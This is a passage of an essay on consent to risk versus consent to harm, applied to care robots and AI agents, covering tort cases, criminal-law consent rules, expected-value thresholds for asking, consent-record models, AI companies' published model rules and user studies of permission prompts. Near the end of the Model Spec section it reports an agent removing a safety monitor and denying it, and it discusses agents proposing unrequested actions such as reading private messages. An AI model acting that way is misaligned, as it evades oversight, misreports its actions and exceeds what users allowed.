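One of Simons's cases stretches the exception too far. Two acquaintances are staying in a cabin. While one sleeps, the other hears drunken strangers outside, padlocks the cabin from the outside to protect the sleeper, and goes to talk to them. Simons would not hold him liable for false imprisonment. But locking someone in a cabin is not minor, even for a few minutes, and he could have woken his companion in seconds. Feinberg's condition that there be no time to ask is the better test here, unless the danger was very pressing.

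Even when asking immediately beforehand would spoil a surprise, it may be possible to ask earlier. Simons points out that someone could ask a friend days in advance whether she minds being tickled. The more upsetting the surprise might be, the stronger the case for asking in advance. At "Misery Manor", which Simons bases on a real attraction, customers pay for staff to kidnap them, tie them up, cover them in tarantulas and hold them under water. A long waiver describes all this, and customers can use a safe word to end it at any time. Simons thinks a customer who then suffers months of nightmares would probably have no claim. The staff can do each of these things without warning because the customer has agreed to all of them in advance.

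All these exceptions no longer apply once the actor knows that the person would object, as when a colleague has told you that he dislikes shaking hands.

### What three criminal codes demand

Tort law requires people who rely on apparent consent to take reasonable steps to find out whether it is real. Some legislatures have written a version of this duty into the criminal law on sexual offences, but they disagree about how much it should require.

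Under section 273.2 of Canada's *Criminal Code*, in its wording since December 2018, a mistaken belief in consent is no defence if the accused did not take reasonable steps, in the circumstances known to him at the time, to find out whether the other person was consenting. It is also no defence if there is no evidence that she expressed her agreement through words or active conduct. The Supreme Court of Canada declined in *R v Barton* (2019) to list what counts as a reasonable step, but it held that relying on someone's silence, passivity or ambiguous conduct does not. The requirement can decide a case before anyone considers what the accused believed. In *R v Gagnon* (2018), as Law Times reports, a court martial had acquitted a man after considering whether he honestly believed in consent. The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because, without evidence of reasonable steps, the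 court martial should not have considered that defence.

New South Wales' *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Sexual Consent Reforms) Act 2021* provides that a belief in consent is not reasonable if the accused did not "say or do anything" to find out whether the other person consented, at the time of the sexual activity or within a reasonable time before it. The rule does not apply if the accused proves that a cognitive or mental health impairment was a substantial cause of the failure. It took effect on 1 June 2022, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 61HK Crimes Act 1900 Knowledge About Consent*.

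In England and Wales, under section 1 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, the jury decides whether the accused's belief in consent was reasonable in all the circumstances, "including any steps" the accused took to find out. Such steps count as evidence, but the Act doesn't strictly require them.

Suppose a man sincerely believes, on fairly good grounds, that his partner is willing, but has done nothing to check. In New South Wales, that failure alone makes his belief unreasonable, unless the exception applies. In Canada he will very probably lose the defence, while an English jury could still acquit him.

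A strict rule can also lead to poor decisions. In *The Prejudicial Effects of "Reasonable Steps" in Analysis of Mens Rea*, Vandervort argues that the wording of Canada's rule often undermines decisions about whether the accused had a guilty mind, because it mixes what he knew with what would have been reasonable.

None of these provisions covers a robot in a hospital corridor, but they are useful models for one. A robot could meet the minimum set by the New South Wales rule just by beeping. Canada's rule is a better model for designers because it requires evidence that the other person expressed agreement, an action that a robot can detect and record.

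### Acting, asking or holding back

The earlier formula for how sure an agent must be to act covers only two options, acting and holding back. Asking is a third, and simple arithmetic shows when it is best.

Suppose a robot could start Ana on a harder exercise. Let *p* be the probability that she is willing, *b* the benefit if she is, *w* how bad it is to go ahead if she isn't, and *c* the cost of asking, such as the interruption. Assume for now that she answers truthfully and that the robot respects her answer. The expected values are:

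- Acting without asking: *pb* − (1 − *p*)*w*
- Asking, and acting only if she says yes: *pb* − *c*
- Holding back: 0

If *p* = 0.95, *b* = 10, *w* = 100 and *c* = 1, acting is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so the robot should ask even though it is 95 per cent sure of the answer.

Asking is better than acting unasked whenever (1 − *p*)*w* is greater than *c*. The benefit *b* does not affect this comparison, since a willing person gets it either way. A large benefit is therefore a reason to ask or act rather than hold back, but it is not a reason to act without asking. Asking is better than holding back whenever *pb* is greater than *c*. On these figures, the robot should hold back if *p* is below 10 per cent, act unasked if *p* is above 99 per cent, and ask if *p* is in between. If *c* rose above about 9.1, asking would not be the best option at any value of *p*.

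Suppose the exercise involves tripping Ana on purpose. She has accepted the danger of falling, and the robot may have mistaken this for agreement to be injured. The wrong is much worse, say *w* = 500. The expected value of acting falls to 9.5 − 25 = −15.5, while that of asking is still 8.5. The robot would have to be more than 99.8 per cent sure of her consent to act without asking. In practice, *p* should also be lower, because fewer people agree to injuries than to risks.

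Some people say yes when they are unwilling because they are shy, tired or not listening, and many people habitually approve a machine's requests without reading them. If a share *f* of unwilling people say yes, asking is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*fw* − *c*. With *w* = 100 and *f* = 0.5, that is 9.5 − 2.5 − 1 = 6.

| | Acting | Asking | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 100, truthful answers | 4.5 | **8.5** | 0 |
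| *w* = 500, truthful answers | −15.5 | **8.5** | 0 |
| *w* = 100, half of unwilling people say yes | 4.5 | **6** | 0 |
| *w* = 500, half of unwilling people say yes | −15.5 | −4 | **0** |

In the last row, the robot should not go ahead even if Ana says yes. A yes raises the probability that she is willing from 95 to only about 97.4 per cent (0.95/0.975), and with so much at stake the robot needs about 98. This is a reason to improve the question before giving up on the exercise, because asking becomes worthwhile again once fewer than about a third of unwilling patients say yes.

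### When asking takes too long

The benefit matters again if asking takes up the time needed to help. Suppose Ana is falling, and catching her is worth 200 if she is willing, because it may save her new hip. Let *p* = 0.98, *w* = 100 and *c* = 1. Catching her without asking is worth 196 − 2 = 194. If the question takes three seconds and the fall takes one, asking is worth −1, because Ana hits the floor before she can answer.

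In a slower emergency, a share *s* of the benefit may remain after asking. Asking is then worth 196*s* − 1, which is better than acting without asking only if *s* is above about 99.5 per cent. So even a short delay can justify helping Ana without asking, but a nurse whose patient would be no worse off after a minute's wait should ask first.

Asking in advance avoids the problem. Catching Ana unasked carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*w* = 2, and she can expect 0.1 falls over twenty sessions, so asking beforehand prevents a loss of about 0.2 on average. Adding one sentence to the sign-up conversation is probably a smaller burden than that.

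### From calendar software to AI agents

Software researchers have studied thresholds like these since at least the 1990s. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. At low probabilities LookOut did nothing, at middle ones it asked, and at high ones it opened the calendar and tried to fill in the appointment. Horvitz derived the two thresholds by comparing the expected value of each option, and noted that they vary with the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone deep in another task, so the program should require a higher probability before opening it. Doing nothing is worse for someone in a rush, which lowers the threshold. If a user ignored the question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture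 and disappeared.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents built on large language models. The agent considers the possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its decision, and asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the burden on the user. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

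*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user corrects the agent afterwards. In simulated household tasks, where no such correction was possible, the agent satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. An agent trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering task, where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the agent calculated that asking first often gained nothing. Skipping the question is sensible when the risk is a badly worded answer, but less so when a robot might make a trip it cannot undo.

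When to ask matters as well as whether. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that compete for limited human attention and can search for an answer themselves. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy is to search up to a certain number of times and then ask, and that this number grows without limit when asking is burdensome enough.

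That policy suits missing facts, but not missing permission. An agent can search Ana's records for permission she gave earlier, but searching can't create permission if she never gave it.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates these two reasons for asking. An agent told to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder may not know which file the user means, and even if it does, it may still lack permission to delete that file permanently. Pochampally gave ten models 156 short scenarios and let them act, ask for permission, ask for information or refuse. Every model was 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to take the proposed action when the user had not requested it. But a majority of the three students who labelled the scenarios would still have acted in 8 of 12 such cases.

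Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and all ten models stopped to ask less often when doing these tasks than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 per cent to 4.2 per cent. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but interviewing an agent may not show whether it will ask permission when it acts. In another test, a written rule settled the right decision, and the three models tested followed it at least 97 per cent of the time. Developers would do better to write down when an agent must ask than to trust its judgment.

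### Filtering before weighing

A serious fault in the calculation is that a large enough benefit can outweigh any refusal. Suppose the hospital could learn something from tripping Ana that would spare future patients many falls, and that this is worth 1,000. If she has flatly refused, *p* is 0, but tripping her is still worth 1,000 − 500 = 500, while not tripping her is worth 0. Anyone who thinks Ana has a right not to be tripped will say that the benefit to future patients doesn't entitle the hospital to override her refusal.

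Setting *w* higher doesn't solve the problem, since somebody can always imagine a larger benefit. Making *w* infinite is worse, because the robot could then never act on a yes either, as there is always some tiny chance that it misheard.

A better reply is to use consent as a filter. The agent first rules out every option it lacks permission for, then weighs the rest. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, build this into a general model of agents that offer help unprompted. They insist that a lack of authorisation must not be treated as a penalty that enough benefit can offset. Their agent keeps a ledger of what the user has permitted, for what purpose and until when, and only a verified act of consent, change or withdrawal can alter it. The agent may estimate what the user would probably allow, but that estimate never counts as permission. If the agent does not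 know whether it is authorised, it may not act, but it may still be allowed to ask. Even a permitted act is ruled out if the chance of severe loss is above a set limit.

The filter and the calculation sometimes lead to different choices in ordinary cases too. If *p* is 0.995 in the first example, acting without asking is worth 9.45 and asking is worth 8.95, but an agent with a filter still asks. It gives up half a point on average so that Ana makes the decision. That trade seems fair, and Simons's rule requires it.

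The filter needs exceptions, because without them the robot would have to let Ana fall. Designers can add the emergency rule and harmless taps on the arm as general permissions, and record them in the ledger separately from Ana's own consent.

A filter also cannot remove uncertainty, because someone still has to decide what counts as verified consent. Each ledger entry has to show whether Ana agreed to an act, to a chance of injury, or to the injury itself. Otherwise, an agent could trip her on purpose and still pass its own check. If the entries show this, filtering first is the better method, and the calculation is still useful for choosing among permitted options, including whether a question is worth Ana's time.

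### What a good question contains

"Are you ready to continue?" is a poor question, because Ana could say yes without learning anything. A good question tells her what the robot will do, what might go wrong, whether anyone means to hurt her, and that she can refuse. For the tripping exercise, a physiotherapist might say:

> "The robot will push you off balance on purpose, about five times, so that you can practise catching yourself. You'll be in a harness, but about one session in a thousand still ends in a fall. The straps will almost certainly bruise your hips. You don't have to do this. If you'd rather not, we'll carry on with ordinary walking, and if you say 'stop' at any point, the robot will stop pushing and hold you steady."

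The physiotherapist should mention the fall and the bruises in separate sentences, because Ana is accepting a risk of falling but agreeing to be bruised. If the physiotherapist said only that "falls and bruises can happen", Ana would think both were accidents.

Consent also depends on purpose. Under the New South Wales statute, a person who is mistaken about the nature or purpose of a sexual activity does not consent to it, and agreeing to one activity is not by itself agreeing to another. By the same reasoning, if the hospital also wants to test a new motor, it should tell Ana, because she may accept a push for her own recovery but not for the manufacturer's research.

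An agent should ask for permission in a separate question. If it asks Ana, "Shall we do the tripping exercise now or after lunch?", she may choose a time without considering whether she wants to do it at all. Pochampally's results show that combined questions cause confusion. After a plain yes to a simple permission question, models went ahead 97.5 per cent of the time. They did so 75 per cent of the time when the question mixed permission with a request for information, and 33 per cent when it was about timing. The models were probably right to hesitate, since a yes to "now or later?" doesn't specify a time.

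Telling Ana that she may refuse is not enough if refusing is difficult. The physiotherapist should ask while Ana is sitting down, not in the middle of a walk. Silence should count as a no, and declining should take no more effort than agreeing. These measures lower *f*, the share of unwilling people who say yes.

Asking good questions takes time, so an agent should ask only before acts that call for it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether an agent's action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it. The study recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions. If a robot asks Ana before every step, she will soon say yes without listening. It could ask once about ordinary walking and ask again only if something important changes, such as the route, the speed or her condition.

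### When the person cannot answer

If Ana is asleep or sedated and nothing is urgent, the robot should wait until she can answer. A delay of a few hours usually matters less than letting her decide.

If waiting would be harmful, the agent should next check whether she has already said what she wants, perhaps in written instructions or to a nurse. If she has not, the agent should go to someone with the power to decide for her, as the emergency rule requires when there is time. For a child, that is normally a parent. For an adult, it may be someone she has appointed or a guardian named by a court. Many American states also list relatives who can decide, but in England a husband or wife has no automatic power to consent to an adult's treatment. The agent should therefore not accept consent from someone just because they are at the bedside.

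People nearby may still be able to provide evidence. A visitor can say whether Ana usually minds being touched, and a physiotherapist can say whether the exercise is safe, but neither can waive her rights.

Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person who oversees an AI agent needs to understand the situation and have both the authority and the practical power to intervene. A daughter deciding for her mother may have the authority, but a text message that reads "Approve balance protocol?" gives her neither the understanding nor the power to intervene. She should get the same explanation her mother would have had, and a way to stop the exercise.

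An AI agent that works for one person can easily ask that person for consent when it should ask someone else. If a user's assistant wants to forward a colleague's medical details, the user's approval is not enough, because the details are the colleague's. Similarly, the physiotherapist who operates the walking robot can tell it to speed up, but can't agree to a fall on Ana's behalf.

Sometimes the person affected is unable to consent. In one of Simons's examples, the police have a tip that a man is threatening his wife with a gun. She answers the door but is too drunk to understand when they try to explain. When her husband appears, they carry her to the police car. The emergency rule protects them. They were right to try to explain first, since she might have understood.

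Someone deciding on another person's behalf should also respect that person's known wishes. If Ana told her daughter last month that she would rather fall than have a machine grab her, the daughter should refuse on Ana's behalf, even if the daughter herself would be happy for the robot to catch her.

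## Consent in the design and written rules of machines

A nurse can remember that Ana agreed to be pushed off balance but not to be injured, but a robot needs that agreement in a form its software can check. Computer scientists have proposed ways to record consent, and the companies that make the leading AI models have published rules on how those models should respond to people's choices. These proposals and rules handle refusals and changes of mind fairly well, but they distinguish much less well between accepting a danger and agreeing to be injured.

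### Building agents around consent

Singh (2022) argues in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that software agents should rely on consent when their decisions affect other people. Earlier research on responsible AI had mostly dealt with the design stage, for example through checklists for developers, whereas Singh focuses on what an agent does once it is running. If Alice's agent is about to post a photograph of her with some friends, it should get her friends' consent as well as hers, because the picture also affects their privacy.

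Singh thinks that trolley problems, in which someone must choose which people a runaway trolley will kill, are little help in designing such agents. They describe a single decision by one person who knows exactly what will happen, whereas a walking robot makes thousands of decisions and seldom knows for certain how any of them will turn out. Trolley problems also leave no room for consent to risk, because if everyone knows that the trolley will kill the man on the track, he can only consent to being killed or refuse.

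Singh holds that anyone whom an action affects adversely, "or potentially so", should ideally consent to it. Read strictly, this view brings back the paralysis problem, since the robot potentially affects every visitor in the corridor. The word "ideally" allows exceptions, but Singh gives no test for them. Steigleder's requirement of a sufficient reason is a better rule when people face only small risks.

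Singh also lists what makes consent valid, using a framework from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Besides meeting the usual requirements of being free, competent and informed, the person must consent visibly, pay attention and meet any legal conditions, such as a minimum age. Whoever seeks her consent must not mislead or dominate her. Most clicks on "I agree" fall short of these standards. They are visible, but few users can work out how a company will combine their data, and the company will not negotiate its terms.

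Nearly all these criteria concern how a person came to agree. Ana could meet every one of them, and the robot might still not know whether she had accepted a risk of injury or agreed to the injury. Singh's idea of *consentability*, the kinds of consent that a system gives its members the power to grant, offers a way to tell the two apart. A hospital's software could let patients accept a stated risk on a screen, but require a conversation with a physiotherapist before anyone could enter consent to an injury.

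Singh wrote that nobody in AI had studied consent, which overlooks Sarathy and colleagues' work on a robot waiter. But they had described what a robot would need to know, rather than a precise record it could consult.

### A record with five parts

Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, supply such a record. They write it as ⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩:

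- *G* is the giver, who consents.
- *R* is the receiver, who wants to act.
- *N* is the set of norms the two have agreed on.
- *g* is the receiver's stated goal.
- *t* is the action that needs consent.

An action consists of its effects, which are statements that become true when the receiver performs it, and the thing it affects, which belongs to the giver. The norms usually include an authorisation and a commitment. The authorisation permits the action while certain conditions hold, and can expire. The commitment binds the receiver to achieve the stated goal once the action has had its effects. The giver and receiver can also add prohibitions. For example, someone might lend a friend a car for moving house but forbid parking it in a dangerous street.

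Apeiron and colleagues apply the model to Facebook's Tag Suggestions, a feature that proposed names for the faces in photographs. Facebook allegedly stored people's biometric data without their consent, which an Illinois law prohibits. In the model, a user lets Facebook scan a photograph to suggest a tag. Storing biometric data is a different action, so the general prohibition on it still applies.

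A record is always in one of seven states. The same request could reach any of them:

| State | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Negotiating | Facebook asks to scan a photograph, both to suggest a tag and to collect biometric data |
| Deferred | The user agrees only to the tag, and Facebook rejects that condition |
| Active | Facebook accepts the condition and may now scan |
| Unrealised | The user deletes the account before Facebook scans anything |
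| Renegotiate | The user changes the settings before the scan, which withdraws consent |
| Honoured | Facebook scans the photograph, suggests a tag and stores no biometric data |
| Violated | Facebook scans the photograph but never suggests a tag |

The scan may run only if the consent record is active. This improves on a consent field that contains only "yes", because the software can check who agreed, to what, for what purpose, and whether the agreement still holds. If any of these details change, the old consent no longer covers the scan.

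Consent in the model lasts until someone visibly changes it or it expires, so a parent who lends a child the car and falls asleep is still consenting. This rule suits photographs better than patients, because a patient who faints in the walking robot cannot say "stop". The hospital could deal with this by making "Ana is awake and responsive" a condition of the authorisation.

The commitment is more awkward because a receiver violates the agreement if it performs the action without achieving its goal. That is reasonable if the goal is to suggest a tag, but if the goal is for Ana to walk unaided, the hospital would violate the agreement after the first session. The hospital should promise only what it controls, such as twenty minutes of supervised practice.

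The model can also represent insincere agents, because it lets a receiver state a goal that differs from its real one. A manufacturer could write "rehabilitation" when it mainly wanted to test a motor. Under Singh's honesty criterion, Ana's consent would then be invalid, but her record would still look valid.

### Whether the record can hold a risk

The effects of an action in this model are certain, so the model can't easily represent Ana's agreement to ordinary walking practice, which has a 1 in 200 chance of a fall.

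If the hospital omits falls from the list of effects, the record doesn't show that Ana accepted any danger. If it adds "Ana falls", the record shows that she authorised an action that makes her fall every time, which is Posner's mistake in formal notation. That authorisation also doesn't cover the sessions in which she doesn't fall, because an action with different effects counts as a different action.

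As a workaround, the hospital could list the effect "Ana has been exposed to a 1 in 200 chance of falling", which does become true at every session. This correctly separates the exposure from the fall. However, the software would treat the whole phrase only as a label. It could not calculate that a 1 in 300 chance is smaller or that a 1 in 20 chance is ten times larger, and no number of falls would count as evidence that the label was wrong.

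The model handles deliberate injury better. Tripping Ana is a separate action that she never authorised, so the robot may not do it, however safe tripping her would be. The model has trouble only with harms that may or may not follow from an action she did authorise, but those are the harms at issue when someone accepts a danger.

### An invented extension with probabilities

One repair is to attach a maximum probability to each permitted effect. The version here is an invented illustration and not part of Apeiron and colleagues' model. Let *q*(*e*) be the highest chance of effect *e* that Ana has allowed in one session. The robot may perform action *t* only if the probability of *e*, given *t*, is no greater than *q*(*e*) for every effect on the list. (Unlisted harms would need a tiny default maximum, since a limit of zero would forbid every action.)

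Probability alone is not enough. Two surgical patients can each face a 2 per cent chance of losing a spleen when only one has agreed to its removal. So the record also needs to show whether the robot may bring about the effect on purpose. If Ana said yes to the physiotherapist's question about the tripping exercise, her entry might be:

| Effect | Maximum chance per session | May the robot aim at it? |
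|---|---|---|
| The robot pushes Ana off balance | 100% | Yes |
| The straps bruise her hips | 100% | No |
| Ana falls | 0.1% | No |

The last column distinguishes the bruises from the pushes. Without it, the robot could bruise her on purpose. The middle column distinguishes the bruises, which she agreed to as practically certain, from the fall, which she accepted only as a risk.

The agreed norms should require the robot to keep falls as unlikely as it reasonably can, not just below the maximum, because Ana never gave up her claim to reasonable care. Otherwise, if the exercise causes a fall in only 1 session out of 5,000, a robot programmed to finish quickly might push harder until the chance reached 1 in 1,000, and it would still pass the check.

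The permission should also expire. If it ends after twenty sessions, Ana's chance of at least one fall is at most about 2 per cent, provided the sessions are independent.

Violations of such a record would be much harder to detect. One fall would prove little, because Ana accepted a small chance of it, and so would twenty sessions without one. If the true risk were 1 in 250, four times what she allowed, she would still have a 92 per cent chance of finishing the course without falling. Over 10,000 sessions, the hospital should expect 10 falls at the permitted rate and 40 at the higher one. At the permitted rate, the chance of 20 or more falls would be only about 0.3 per cent. The hospital therefore has to look for violations across all its patients, since a program that checks one record at a time would miss them.

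### Telling a care robot to do no harm

Programming the robot to do no harm would not remove the need for records of patients' consent. Stretching a stiff shoulder hurts, a harness leaves bruises, and every move from bed to chair carries some chance of a fall. A robot that avoided all of these would be useless, and it would harm patients who get pressure sores if nobody turns them. The rule must therefore mean something like "do not injure people wrongfully". To decide which injuries are wrongful, the designers need to know what each patient has agreed to.

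Designers also have to decide which harms a robot should prevent. In Isaac Asimov's fiction, the First Law of Robotics forbids robots to injure people or to stand by while they come to harm. In his story *Little Lost Robot* (1947), workers at a space station knowingly expose themselves to short doses of radiation, and the robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The authorities therefore have some robots built without the duty to prevent harm. Susan Calvin, a robot expert, points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was fast enough to catch the weight, and then not catch it.

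Both halves of the problem would arise on a hospital ward. A robot with an unlimited duty to prevent harm would stop patients from taking risks they were entitled to take, for example by locking the door on an icy day. A robot with no duty to prevent harm could let go of Ana in mid-step and let her fall.

A robot should at least prevent harm from anything it has started, so once Ana is leaning on it, it has to keep supporting her. It should also prevent the harms that people rely on it to prevent. If the hospital takes away Ana's walking frame because the robot will catch her, and the robot then fails to catch her, she is worse off than she was with the frame. For other dangers, such as a patient choking across the room, it can usually call a nurse with almost no effort.

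Dangers that a competent patient accepts for herself need different treatment. If Ana decides to walk to the window alone, the robot may warn her and offer support, but should not block her way. If she falls, it should still fetch help, because accepting the risk of a fall does not mean she agreed to be left on the floor.

These duties can conflict. Catching Ana may mean knocking over a visitor, and "do no harm" doesn't settle the choice, since either option may hurt someone. OpenAI (2025) instructed its models to default to inaction when their most basic principles conflict. That is reasonable for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but it is a poor rule for a robot that is holding someone up.

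### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic publishes a long document about the character and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, and uses it to train them. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the current approach in January. The document applies to general-purpose models, so a specialised model inside a hospital robot might follow other rules. Anthropic expects to keep revising it, and this section describes the wording as of late May 2026.

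*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) lists eight factors that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm. One is whether someone consented, as when a user wants information that could be "harmful to only themselves". Others include the harm's probability, severity and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people involved.

Consent is therefore one consideration to weigh among others, so a large enough benefit could outweigh a refusal. Claude's seven hard constraints work as filters, ruling out actions whatever their benefit, but they cover catastrophes such as biological weapons, along with child sexual abuse material, and none concerns a patient who has refused. Askell and Carlsmith would presumably expect ordinary ethical judgment to protect her, and in most cases it probably would.

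Under a separate passage on personal autonomy, Claude may express concern when someone wants to take part in a "legal but very dangerous activity", but should respect that the decision is theirs. This is close to the right treatment of accepted danger, because it leaves the choice with the person without suggesting that Claude may make the activity more dangerous.

Neither the list of factors nor the passage on autonomy distinguishes accepting a risk of injury from agreeing to be injured. Suppose one adult asks for help training to dive deep on a single breath, and another asks for help breaking his own finger. Both requests could harm only the person making them. The diver wants to come back up unhurt, so safety advice helps him, but the other man wants the injury, so better help makes it more certain. Claude would probably treat the two differently because of the instructions to care about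 users' wellbeing, but it would have to work out the distinction itself.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The new version has five values: human agency, care, honesty and transparency, minimising harm, and faithfulness to what people intend. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

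Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A fall is a foreseeable consequence of walking practice whether or not Ana has accepted the risk, so this value does not settle what her acceptance changes.

The value of human agency is more useful here. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about choices users may regret, such as sending an angry email. The model can raise the possibility of regret and help the user think about it, but it should not act as though the user had already made the choice it predicts. This is a good rule, and it restates Dworkin's objection to hypothetical consent as an instruction to a machine.

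OpenAI treats self-harm differently from other dangerous choices. The October 2025 version gave self-harm instructions as an example of how a model might cause harm by doing what a user asked, and described such cases as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. The model must refuse or give only a safe answer when a user's instructions fall into certain categories. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company extended its self-harm guidance that month to cover signs of delusions and mania.

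Adults who accept a danger mostly get a warning and a free choice, while those who ask for help injuring themselves are refused. This roughly matches the distinction between consent to risk and consent to harm, but OpenAI draws the line by topic. That line would not help an agent decide whether a patient who says "I don't mind a few bruises" is accepting a risk of bruises or agreeing to be bruised.

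In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that treat self-harm and dangerous activities alike. The model should refuse to take part in either, offer safer alternatives, and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. In announcing these protections, OpenAI also mentioned extra care with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

Stricter rules for minors make sense, because they are less able to consent to serious risks and a parent usually has a say. But a sixteen-year-old who plans to jump a skateboard down some steps is not asking to be hurt, and may well jump anyway. Advice to wear a helmet and try lower steps would serve her better than a flat refusal, and the instruction to offer safer alternatives allows this. Askell and Carlsmith rely instead on the general factor of vulnerability, under which Claude should be more careful in consumer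 products, where vulnerable people are more likely to use it.

### When the model should check

Both companies want their models to ask questions, but not too many. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but they count checking in more than necessary during simple tasks as a fault. According to Mowshowitz, under the new Model Spec the model should check when it expects that the user might not endorse the request on reflection, and should seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed.

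OpenAI has also had a more specific rule for agents since September 2025. An agent may act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, which covers the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. This rule is the closest either company comes to Apeiron and colleagues' record. A list of acceptable risks would be a natural addition.

Under a companion rule, agents should limit side effects, disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. Since the October 2026 revision, users can explicitly override this rule. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though Claude Opus, which Mowshowitz consulted, predicted that it would make little practical difference. The change is harmless if the side effects are limited to the user. But the user has no right to waive other people's protection from side effects, just as the physiotherapist cannot accept a fall on Ana's behalf.

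Neither approach specifies what a model should assume when it is unclear whether someone has accepted a risk or agreed to a harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and adds, "I don't mind if we lose a few files." The user is probably accepting the risk of losing files by accident. An agent that deletes files on purpose to save space has mistaken this for permission to delete them, even if it deletes fewer than an accident might have.

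A short written rule would cover both the files and the bruises:

> "If a person accepts a risk, keep trying to prevent the harm. Do not cause the harm on purpose, or do anything certain to cause it, unless the person has agreed to the harm itself. If you cannot tell whether they agreed to the harm or only to the risk, assume only the risk, and ask before going further."

The emergency rule would remain an exception. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to rules, but they accept that rules make more sense when mistakes are severe. Deliberately injuring someone who accepted only a risk is a severe mistake. Pochampally's tests also suggest that models follow a clear written rule about permission more reliably than they judge for themselves. Worked examples would help too, if they include difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have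 obvious answers.

A model may not follow even a good rule. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A hospital should therefore have a separate, much simpler program check Ana's consent record before the robot's arm moves, rather than rely on the model that plans her exercises to follow the rule. The planning model should not be able to edit that record.

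## What people do when machines ask permission

A consent record can show that Ana said yes, but not whether she listened to the question or felt free to refuse. Several studies from 2026 looked at how people answer AI agents that ask permission to spend money, delete files or read messages. Research on robots that touch people is older, but it has mostly measured whether people liked the contact.

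### Choosing "Ask me first"

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were needed to do what the participant had asked. The other seven, such as reading the participant's private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond the request.

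One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. A third group first chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

One might expect people who set their own rules to be the best protected, but they were the worst:

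| How the group gave permission | Participants | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 34 | 40% | 40% |
| AI reviewer referred some actions | 44 | 46% | 46% |
| Set rules in advance | 35 | 67% | 60% |

Participants in the third group chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. When the assistant asked, they usually said yes. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

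The 67 per cent is a little misleading, because people who had chosen "Never" for private information weren't asked whether their messages could be read, so some of the most cautious answers are missing. But this can't explain the whole difference, because if we also count the actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60 per cent went ahead, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. Yan could not establish why. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the danger, although they did not report feeling more in control than the others.

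It is also unclear how many of these approvals were careless. In 56 cases, the assistant asked to do the kind of thing that the participant, when questioned beforehand, had said it should never do. Participants approved 24 of these requests. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, since it is easier to rule out an unspecified "optional add-on" than $12 of travel insurance just before a trip.

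The participants had no real money or data at stake, so they had less reason to refuse than they would outside the study. Yan also put all the later recruits in the group that set rules, though the result was similar among the earlier participants, whom the software had assigned at random.

Choosing "Ask me first" only postpones the decision, although it sounds cautious. All the assistant's attempts to read private information were unrequested, so "Never" would have stopped them without blocking anything people had asked for. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, but they could not have known in advance that every attempt would be unrequested. Ana, by contrast, may already know that she never wants the robot to seize her. If so, the hospital should record her refusal instead of having the robot ask her at every session.

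### Approving without reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

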